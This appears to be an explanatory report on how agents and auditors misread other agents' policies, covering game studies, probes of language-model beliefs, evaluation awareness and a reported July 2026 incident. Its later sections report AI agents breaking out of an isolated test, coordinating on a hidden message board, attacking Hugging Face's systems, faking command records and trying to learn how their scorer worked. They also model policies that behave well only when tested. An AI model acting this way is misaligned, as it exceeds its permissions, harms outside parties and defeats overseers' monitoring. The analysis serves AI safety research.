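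These results weaken the 2019 conclusion that an agent needs a model of human behaviour to work well with people. Enough variety among training partners can partly replace human data, but only if the partners vary in the right way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner trained to maximise the score makes onion soup. When an agent trained with those partners meets a person who dislikes onions and has started a tomato soup, it spoils the person's plan. The person has a different goal from the training partners, rather than less skill or another convention for reaching the same goal, so adding more partners trained on the same reward wouldn't prepare the agent for them.

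*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) studied human players in the ring-shaped kitchen and found that the self-play convention worked well in about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. An agent that knew only this convention would therefore often have seemed to understand its partner.

### Why self-play looked safer in Go

Self-play had produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, although those programs had never trained with people either. Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play worked there because Go is competitive. In their example of a competitive game, an agent expects its opponent to play well and chooses a move that should earn 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, and the agent earns 7. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that would earn 8 if its partner played well, but the partner makes a mistake and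 both earn only 1.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that follows an equilibrium policy can't do worse on average than its equilibrium payoff, whatever its opponent does. This holds even if the agent is quite wrong about its opponent. But a Go program only approximates an equilibrium policy, and self-play improves it mainly in positions that its own style of play produces.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker, which was not a strong player in general, won by steering the game towards unusual positions in which KataGo misjudged whether a large ring of its own stones was safe. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat KataGo unaided.

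KataGo's confidence in those positions was probably reasonable given its training, since copies of KataGo were unlikely to create them. Its many wins over copies and human experts could not reveal the weakness, because neither played for such positions. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against such attackers. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same idea.

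## How do language-model agents misread each other?

Language-model agents misread opponents partly because the behavior they observe fits more than one policy, and partly because they abandon correct conclusions or fail to act on them. KataGo's weakness appeared only in unusual positions, but these errors occur in very simple games. Researchers can also trace them more closely, because a language model can write out its reasoning and answer questions about its opponent, and researchers can record its internal activity if its developers have released it openly.

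### Mistaking tit-for-tat for a constant defector

The clearest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube read a model's beliefs after each sentence of its reasoning. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games, 50 against each of five fixed policies: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, a random player that cooperated half the time, grim, and tit-for-tat. Its prompt gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, and the model was not told that every game would last thirty rounds. It had access to at most the last ten rounds.

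The model soon recognised the constant cooperator. The average probability it gave to the right answer rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten. Against tit-for-tat, that probability fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

The model's own defections helped make tit-for-tat look like a constant defector, because tit-for-tat answered each one by defecting in the next round. If the model then retaliated, mutual defections filled the log, and after ten such rounds it contained nothing else. Unlike the agent that assumed a fixed probability of cooperation, this model could represent tit-for-tat and often named it.

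Whether its mistake was rational depends on what the log contained:

| Last ten rounds | Policies that fit |
|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation throughout | Constant cooperator, tit-for-tat, grim |
| Mutual defection throughout | Constant defector, tit-for-tat, grim after provocation |
| The model defects once, and the other player defects in the next round, then cooperates again | Tit-for-tat |

A random player would produce any one of these sequences less than once in a thousand tries. If the log shows only mutual defection, a model that started with equal priors should assign a probability of about one third to each policy in the second row. It may then guess wrong without any error in reasoning. The evidence in the third row is sufficient, so a model that concludes the other agent always defects has failed to use it.

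In one game against tit-for-tat, the model's probability for the right answer in round 10 stayed close to 1 from about sentence 50 of its reasoning to sentence 67. The model then reconsidered one of its own earlier defections, and by sentence 75 the probability had fallen to nearly 0. A short memory can't explain the drop, because the prompt in round 10 still showed the whole game. Tit-for-tat's cooperation in the first round had already ruled out an opponent that always defects, though the log may still have been consistent with grim trigger.

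In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong answer, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. To find out how many of these were reasoning errors, researchers would have to check whether the visible log in each round ruled out every policy except the correct one.

Even with an ambiguous log, constant defection was a poor reply. With a 70% chance of each further round, defecting forever against a player who also defects earns an expected 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 points. Suppose the model instead cooperates once, defects while it waits for the other player's response, and resumes cooperation only if the other player has cooperated. This earns about 6.93 points against tit-for-tat, and 1 point less than constant defection against a player who always defects. The test therefore has the higher expected score if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 0.22, so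 a model that put that probability at one third should have tried it. The model's average estimate in the last ten rounds was higher still, at 0.43, but that average combines games where the model was confident of tit-for-tat with games where it had all but ruled it out.

### When a wrong identification costs little

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also compared the model's answers before it had written any reasoning with its answers afterwards:

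| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 0.02 → 0.88 | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Constant defector | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Random | 0.00 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.35 |

The model identified the random player 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, yet it gave the best action, defection, a probability of 0.87. Against a random player, defecting averages 3 points and cooperating averages 1.5, and the model's choice doesn't affect its opponent's later moves. Defection is also best against a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a provoked grim player, so the model could choose the best action without identifying which of these it faced.

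Good play is weak evidence of a correct belief. A program that always defected would have outscored the model against the first three opponents without having any beliefs. The high score against grim is also misleading, because defection becomes the right choice only after the model has triggered grim's retaliation and lost the chance to cooperate.

The model most needed a correct belief when playing against tit-for-tat, but with reasoning it played worse against that opponent, even though it identified it no less accurately. The model probably tended to cooperate with every opponent before it reasoned and to defect afterwards. The early 0.71 would then reflect a cooperative habit that happened to suit tit-for-tat.

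### Stated and internal beliefs

A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues estimated which words a model's intermediate layers were tending towards during one tit-for-tat round. Words about exploitation appeared in these estimates 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model first wrote about being exploited.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the stated and internal beliefs of three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played repeated games with two actions, in which the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability. They also played a simplified poker with three players and twenty cards, and The Chameleon, in which everyone but one player knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the players vote on who doesn't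 know the word.

To get a stated belief, the researchers asked the model. To get an internal one, they used a linear probe. Just before a model chooses an action, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies these by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and converts the result into probabilities:

$$\text{internal belief} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The researchers fitted *W* and *b* on games where they knew the right answer and tested them on other games. They did not change the language model.

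The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of five targets: the opponent's action probabilities, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, an opponent's card, and the chameleon's identity. The models' statements were more accurate for the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method instead.

Both kinds of belief were less accurate when an inference took several steps. Probes of the larger models identified which of two types an opponent was more than 75% of the time when this only required comparing its moves with two stated strategies. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. The evidence was probably sufficient to identify the opponent's type, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing, did better on the two-colour version than on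 the simpler one.

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each move. In one of their prompts, the first type plays action A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Seeing A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. The researchers compared the logarithm of the actual change in odds with the logarithm of the correct change.

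Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in the early rounds of the repeated games, but too little in later rounds. For example, if the evidence should multiply the odds by 0.44, an agent whose log-odds change by half the correct amount would multiply them by 0.67 and need twice as much evidence to reach the same conclusion. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct internal updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. Noise in the probe may account for part of this, but the models' stated beliefs also got worse. A belief that is updated too little is not rational in the sense used here, even if the model started with the right types and a sensible prior.

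### What a linear probe can show

A successful probe shows that the model's internal state contains information in a form that later layers could easily read. It does not by itself show that the model inferred that information or uses it.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models had computed anything themselves by training the same simple kind of predictor directly on the moves and payoffs that Llama had seen. This predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so Llama must have done some of the computation. But it did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's action probabilities, so a probe for that target may just be counting moves that the model has stored.

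The researchers tested whether the models used this information by shifting the models' internal states in the direction that the probe associated with a particular opponent. In the repeated games, this moved a model's choices closer to its actual play against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance. The internal beliefs therefore influenced the models' actions, but only weakly.

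Probes of this kind are poorly suited to finding wrong beliefs, because researchers train them to find the truth. Suppose the 14-billion-parameter model had stored every move its tit-for-tat opponent made. A probe might learn to output "tit-for-tat" from those moves even while the model still treated its opponent as one that always defected. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information a linear probe can extract, and they say this need not be a belief in the sense used in philosophy or cognitive science.

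To find out what a model believes, right or wrong, researchers could instead train a probe to predict the model's own answers or actions. Sobotka and colleagues also tried this, and found that the models' stated beliefs were easier than the truth to read from their internal states. Neither kind of probe can identify which of two policies an opponent follows if the log fits both equally well.

### Failing to act on a correct belief

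In about 95% of the repeated games, the models would have earned more if they had played the best response to the beliefs decoded from them. Llama's actual play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

The 95% figure is a share of games and doesn't measure the size of the loss. Each model's policy was a set of probabilities, and putting any probability on the worse action lowers the expected payoff, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still fall short in that game. But the models also did worse than their decoded beliefs allowed when Sobotka and colleagues considered only each model's most likely action.

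A more serious doubt is that the decoded belief here was about the opponent's action probabilities, the target that a simple predictor could estimate almost as well from the raw moves. The result is strong evidence that the models made poor use of the information they had, but weaker evidence that they had formed an accurate belief and ignored it. The models' stated beliefs support the second claim better, since best-responding to those beliefs would also have earned more.

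One cause of the poor play was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Switching the order of the options did not remove this preference. An opponent trying to infer Llama's policy from its moves might mistake the preference for a strategy. When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot and the letter mattered less, but payoffs did not consistently improve.

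### Do models overestimate other players' reasoning?

In a game where each level of level-k reasoning has its own best move, a model's move can show how deeply it expects its opponent to reason. Zhang and Sarkar designed or adapted four such games in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026). In one, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

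When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%. Its individual reasoning steps were correct, but beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short, as if its opponent were slightly less sophisticated than described. The prompts also switched at around level 4 from describing the opponent's reasoning in words to giving a level number, so Sonnet may simply have counted levels differently.

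The models were much less consistent when they had to work out the level from thirty past moves. Even when those moves had the least random variation, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the request game, 55% to 66% in a five-player game, 10% to 18% in an auction, and under 3% in a bargaining game.

Some of the answers marked wrong may have been good replies. In the bargaining game, each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent's best demand is 19, so only 18 counts as a correct reply. But under Zhang and Sarkar's formula for random variation, this opponent demands 19 only about four times in ten and usually asks for less. Demanding 18 would then earn about 6 points on average, while demanding 15 would earn about 10. A model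 that read the thirty moves correctly and demanded 15 would still be marked wrong.

A model's move may also not match its belief about its opponent. In their written reasoning, the four models accurately identified a non-strategic opponent, but they often played as though it reasoned several steps ahead. When the correct move was at the extreme of the permitted range, they identified the opponent almost perfectly but played the level-0 move in 64 of 80 trials.

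Some evidence suggests that models overestimate how far people reason. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a 2025 study of the game in which the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Frontier models guessed about 18, while people guessed about 37. A guess of 18 would be right if the other players averaged 27, but it is too low among people, where two thirds of the average is about 25. Among models that all guess 18, the winning number would be 12. A model that guesses 18 therefore overestimates the other players' reasoning when they are people and underestimates it when they are models.

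*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used the same game and reached the conclusion in its title. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can rank people below itself and still expect too much of them. There is less evidence that models assume others are like themselves. A model that guesses 18 may be predicting how people will play, imagining copies of itself, or repeating a number common in its training text. A cleaner test would change only the description of the other players, ask the model what average it expects, and compare its answer with those players' actual average.

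Teo's experiments, reported in a working draft, suggest that models don't revise their expectations much during a game. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played in groups of four, each deciding how many tokens to put into a shared pot. People usually start with about half of their tokens and gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and didn't drop in the last round even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each kind of game. However, a player who sees the others contribute steadily has no reason to expect less, so level contributions alone don't show a failure to update.

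### Deception in *Among Us*

Unlike the opponents discussed so far, the impostors in the video game *Among Us* have a reason to hide what they are doing. A few impostors try to eliminate the rest of the crew, and players hold meetings to discuss whom they suspect and vote someone out. Mirakhor's AmongUs-X benchmark uses *Among Us* to test 21 families of language models across more than 8,700 games. It prompts the models for their beliefs at fixed points in the meetings and uses eight measures to assess how well they detect impostors, deceive and influence others, and ground their claims.

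Ratings based on wins reflected how well crew members detected impostors, but not the impostors' deception. An impostor can win because the crew reasons badly, without making anyone believe anything false.

This finding conflicts with earlier work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), whose paper *Among Us* also used the game to study open-ended deception by language models. A post introducing the paper proposed a rating called Deception ELO and suggested that frontier models win more because they deceive better, not because they detect deception better. Elo ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, so Mirakhor's result is a reason to doubt that they measure deception. The two projects used different versions of the game and different models, so the earlier conclusion may still hold for the games it covered.

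Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games and found that models mostly deceived by being evasive and seldom lied outright. They became more evasive under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. An observer that looked only for false statements would miss most of this deception.

Mirakhor also found that the models' stated beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that suspicions they gave a probability of 70% were true about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated without being able to spot the impostor. For example, if one of five players is the impostor, a model that always gives each player a probability of 20% is perfectly calibrated. Mirakhor's result is therefore compatible with Sobotka and colleagues' finding that models often state their beliefs less accurately than a probe can decode them.

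### Larger models and opponents that adapt

Some of these errors are less common in more capable models. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their tests of stated beliefs on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose internal states they could not inspect. GPT-5 and Sonnet, which reasoned in writing first, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lacked the preference for particular letters. Their belief updating also got worse during long games, but more slowly.

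The 95% figure does not hold for GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning and would have earned more by best-responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games. With a third action, the share rose to 28.1%, so the problem may return in more complicated settings. In Zhang and Sarkar's tests, Sonnet and DeepSeek v4 Pro were no better overall than the two smaller models at inferring an opponent's level from its moves. All these commercial models date from early 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

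The effects of model size and written reasoning are hard to separate in Sobotka and colleagues' games, because the open models had to reply with a single letter, while GPT-5 and Sonnet could first write what they thought of the opponent. Written reasoning seems to help with most opponents, but against tit-for-tat it halved the 14-billion-parameter model's probability of choosing the best action.

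Neither Tirapongprasert and colleagues nor Sobotka and colleagues tested a repeated game against an opponent that was also learning. When two language models play each other, each forms beliefs from moves that may reflect the other's mistakes. Suppose both tend to read retaliation as constant defection, and both see only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, each correctly predicts that the other will defect next, and neither finds out what would happen if it cooperated. Experiments with fixed opponents cannot show how often real pairs reach this state. An agent with a complete log could at least check whether the other had once cooperated, which the model in the Prisoner's Dilemma could no longer do after round 11.

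## How can developers and auditors reasonably misjudge an AI system's policy?

Developers and auditors can reason well and still misjudge an AI system's policy, because testing shows only how it behaves in the situations they try. Similarly, the log of a game in which nobody ever defected doesn't show how the players would respond to defection. An AI system is also harder to judge because it may have beliefs about the test, and because its developer may later run thousands of copies that affect one another.

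### What a clean test supports

Suppose an auditor runs a system on 1,000 independent tasks and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the probability of this result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million runs. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs without a failure, so it takes about three million such runs to show that a system fails less than once in a million.

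The limit is higher if the runs are not independent. If the auditor used 50 tasks and ran each 20 times, and the system always handles a given task in the same way, there are only 50 separate results and the limit is about 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks are impossible and the system breaks its rules on half of those, but every test task has a solution. The system would break its rules in 0.5% of real runs and still pass every test.

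### A policy that behaves well only when tested

Now suppose the auditor considers three policies and gives each a prior probability. A sound policy (70%) never misbehaves. An openly bad policy (20%) misbehaves in 1% of runs, whether or not it is being tested. A test-dependent policy (10%) behaves well whenever the system believes it is being tested.

The openly bad policy would pass 1,000 runs without a failure only about four times in 100,000, so a clean result all but rules it out. The sound policy is certain to pass, and so is the test-dependent policy if it recognises every test. The openly bad policy's probability therefore shifts to these two, raising the sound policy from 70% to 87.5% and the test-dependent policy from 10% to 12.5%.

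The auditor is right to trust the system more after the clean test. But the sound policy is still only seven times as probable as the test-dependent one, as it was before the test. A million more clean runs would not change this ratio, because both policies behave the same way in these tests. If the test-dependent policy misbehaves in 1% of real runs, a system with that policy will fail about 10,000 times in a million real runs, while a system with the sound policy will never fail. The 10,000 failures are more than three times the limit estimated from the clean test, which does not apply to a system that behaves differently in real use.

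The test-dependent policy might not recognise every test. Suppose it misbehaves in one in ten of the runs that it takes to be real:

| Share of tests it recognises | Probability of 1,000 clean runs | Auditor's posterior for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 11.4% |
| 99% | 0.37 | 5.0% |
| 95% | 0.007 | 0.1% |

Suppose a system behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If it fails to recognize even one test in twenty, it will almost certainly misbehave at least once in 1,000 runs. The strength of a clean audit as evidence therefore depends heavily on how often the system could tell it was being audited.

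### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

Researchers often measure awareness by looking for it in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down, since written reasoning can leave out things that influence the model. A stated awareness rate of 20.6% is therefore only the lowest plausible figure for overall awareness. If the reasoning revealed every case, that rate would do an audit little harm, because the auditor could discard the affected runs and keep about 794 of the original 1,000. This would raise the limit on the failure rate only from 0.30% to 0.38%. However,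 the auditor doesn't know how far overall awareness exceeds the stated rate, and the table above shows that the difference between 95% and 100% matters most.

As models get better at recognising tests, it also becomes harder to compare two versions of a model. Suppose both versions misbehave in 5% of the runs they take to be real and never in the runs they recognise as tests. If the older version recognises 2% of tests and the newer one 20.6%, the measured failure rate drops from 4.9% to 4.0%, although the policy has not improved.

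A well-behaved model may notice that a task looks artificial and carry on as usual, so awareness of being tested is not evidence of bad intent. A high rate of suspecting tests also does not show that a model can tell tests from real use. If it suspects a test in 20.6% of tests and also in 20.6% of real tasks, its suspicions do not distinguish the two. An auditor needs to know both rates and whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

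### When the system misunderstands the test

An AI system may recognise a test but be wrong about its purpose. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models this with a hypothetical AI agent whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The agent reports its capability, and a human then decides whether to deploy it.

The human is testing whether the agent tells the truth, and can already see how capable it is. The agent believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and knows only what the agent reports. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The two sides also differ about the human's payoffs:

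| Human's decision | Human's real payoff | What the agent thinks the human gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 if the report was true, −5 if it was false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 |

In the game the agent imagines, it should always report low capability. The human would deploy it anyway, because nine in ten agents have low capability and deploying has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. In the real game, the human can see when a highly capable agent lies about having low capability and rejects it, so the agent would have done better to tell the truth.

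The human in this example knows what the agent believes. A real auditor usually does not, and could misjudge the agent's policy in two ways. An agent that always reports low capability passes the honesty test nine times in ten, because its report is true whenever its capability is low. An auditor who tested only weak systems would have no reason to doubt its honesty. An auditor who caught a strong system lying might conclude that it lies in general, when its policy may be to hide its capabilities only when it thinks they will count against it.

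This case violates game theory's usual assumption that players share a common prior. The agent is certain it is playing one particular game, whether or not that game is the real one. If the agent had reached its mistaken certainty by applying Bayes' rule to a prior it shared with the human, that prior would have to give the real game zero probability, and the human could never have become certain of the real game.

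Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists under certain conditions, but they argue that it is a poor guide to behaviour. The human knows that the game the agent imagines is not being played, so an equilibrium can assign the human any behaviour in that game, even a random choice. The agent would then have to expect random behaviour from someone it considers rational.

One proposal is to work upwards from the deepest belief. For example, suppose an agent thinks that a human expects a truthful report. The agent then predicts that the human will deploy it only if it reports low capability, so its best response is always to report low capability. The human foresees this and deploys the agent only if its report matches what the human can see.

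This "recursive best response" gives a sensible answer when the modeller knows what each side believes about the other, but it does not give an auditor a way to discover those beliefs. It also does not supply the deepest belief, so here Foxabbott and colleagues simply assume that the agent expects the human to expect honesty.

### Inferring what agents believe about each other

Auditors who watch several agents at once have to infer the agents' goals and beliefs together. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studies this with a simulation of two cars on a two-lane road. Both cars want to end up in the same lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants. They drive overcautiously and block each other.

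An inverse game infers the goals that best explain observed behaviour. Most existing methods assume that the agents know each other's goals and that only the observer does not. Khan and colleagues call this level-1 inference. A level-1 observer that saw the two cars holding their positions might conclude that both drivers wanted to stay where they were. The observer would be wrong about both, and would poorly predict what they would do once either one understood the other.

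In level-2 inference, the observer estimates each agent's goal and what each agent thinks the others' goals are. The method treats each agent as playing its own version of the game, takes only that agent's moves from that version, and adjusts the estimates until the combined moves match what happened. This requires four estimates for two agents, compared with two in level-1 inference, and would require 1.44 million for 1,200 agents.

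Khan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error of level-1 inference in a simple class of games. The bound depends on how differently the agents see the game. More data does not remove this error, because the observer's hypotheses do not include the true one.

The driving results are more mixed. During the deadlock, both methods wrongly inferred that the cars were aiming for the middle of the road. Level-2 inference also indicated, again wrongly, that each driver thought the other was aiming there, which would explain the deadlock. When one car began to change lanes, both methods found the cars' true goals. Level-2 inference then recovered one driver's mistaken belief about the other almost exactly, but never fully recovered the other driver's belief. The cars had moved apart by then, and that belief no longer affected how either drove.

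A level-1 observer's mistake about goals may be temporary, and a level-2 observer may be wrong about what an agent has misunderstood. Khan and colleagues tested the method only in the easiest case, on simulated agents that plan as it assumes. Their work still gives auditors an easily overlooked explanation for why an agent holds back, that it may want something and wrongly believe another agent stands in its way.

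### The Hugging Face incident: what OpenAI expected

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI thought it had isolated. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

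OpenAI expected that the agents could not reach the internet. As OpenAI explained in its technical report that August, each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off software environment. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, an internal server that stored copies, so they never had to contact the outside world. They could escape by this route only if Artifactory had a flaw, and they eventually found flaws that nobody had known about.

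The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but this expectation had much weaker support because they all used the same server, Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs had left notes for each other on it using an ordinary shared password, without exploiting any flaw. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. The agents' separate containers were evidence that they could not connect to each other directly, but little evidence that they could not exchange messages through a shared server.

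On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. One agent with an impossible task started a message board on the server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production workers (processes that handle users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

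### What tests of single agents could not have shown

A test with one agent cannot show how that agent responds to messages from others. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their "peers".

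The group also did things that no member could have done alone. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Recruiter agents looked for members with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone, although it acknowledges that it could not measure the milestones' difficulty.

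Testing a small number of agents can also miss behavior that is likely to appear in a larger deployment. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, an auditor who tests 1,000 agents separately has about a 90% chance of seeing none do so. Among 20,000 agents running together, the chance that at least one starts a board is about 86%, and the others then only need to find it to use it.

Testing single agents on the right tasks would have revealed some of this behaviour. OpenAI's own runs had never produced a solution to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. A short test on solvable problems would have missed most of this, but a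 long test of one agent on an impossible problem might have revealed its willingness to break out.

The agents do not fit the auditor's three policies very well. They knew they were being scored, and they broke the rules for the sake of the score. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software used in its public products. An auditor who worries only about systems that behave better in tests than in use could overlook one that behaves worse in tests.

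### What the agents believed about their scorer

The agents also had a false belief. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they did not submit it, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this check, so the flag alone would have been enough.

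The belief was probably reasonable, since it came from the published description of the test and was risky to check. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that tried the flag and failed could not try again. Like the entrant that expected a fight, most agents had more to lose from checking than they expected to gain. Some did arrange for automatic messages to go back to the board after they had submitted.

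This belief affects how we should interpret the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find out from other people's ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. METR's account fits the agents' situation better, because they could already generate every flag and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how OpenAI scored them would be baffled by the attack, since they could already pass, and might conclude that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake. That observer would be making the level-1 mistake, but about the agents' view of the scorer rather than a driver's view of the other car.

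METR's evidence is limited because it had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR saw were small tests, but it cannot rule out larger ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless OpenAI means only that no agent altered a log after it was written. METR also found no sign of agents doing this.

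### Was OpenAI's expectation reasonable?

In its defence, OpenAI says the incident was an outlier that required three things to coincide: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI's reviews after the attack found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training, but by then it had its latest methods and knew what to look for.

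The three ingredients were not independent, however. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, and searching led agents to the board. The ingredients were therefore more likely to coincide than three independent events, which would coincide once in a thousand tries if each had a one-in-ten chance. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents.

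There had also been warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of them or failed to act:

- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. Within a week, other agents were using the server to exchange notes.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet this way. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
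- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they had found.

Outside evidence supported the same conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. The Decoder reports that the underlying study documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

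Whether OpenAI's misjudgment was reasonable depends on when it was made and who made it. Before May, OpenAI could reasonably expect that agents would not reach the internet, though it had little basis for assuming that they could not communicate. By the end of June, staff had seen agents do both. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, so an individual leader's belief may have been rational given the evidence that reached them. The company as a whole had the evidence but did not use it, which is closer to an agent miscounting its log than to an agent having an uninformative log.

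OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the July crash is harder to defend than the original design. OpenAI could have explained the break-in as a flaw that it had now fixed, or as the work of agents that would keep looking for flaws. Suppose someone began 80% sure of the first explanation, and gave a second break-in by a different route a 10% chance under that explanation and an 80% chance under the other. The agents had used one route in May and another in June, so this person's confidence in the first explanation should have fallen to one third. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

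## How can an agent detect a wrong belief or limit its cost?

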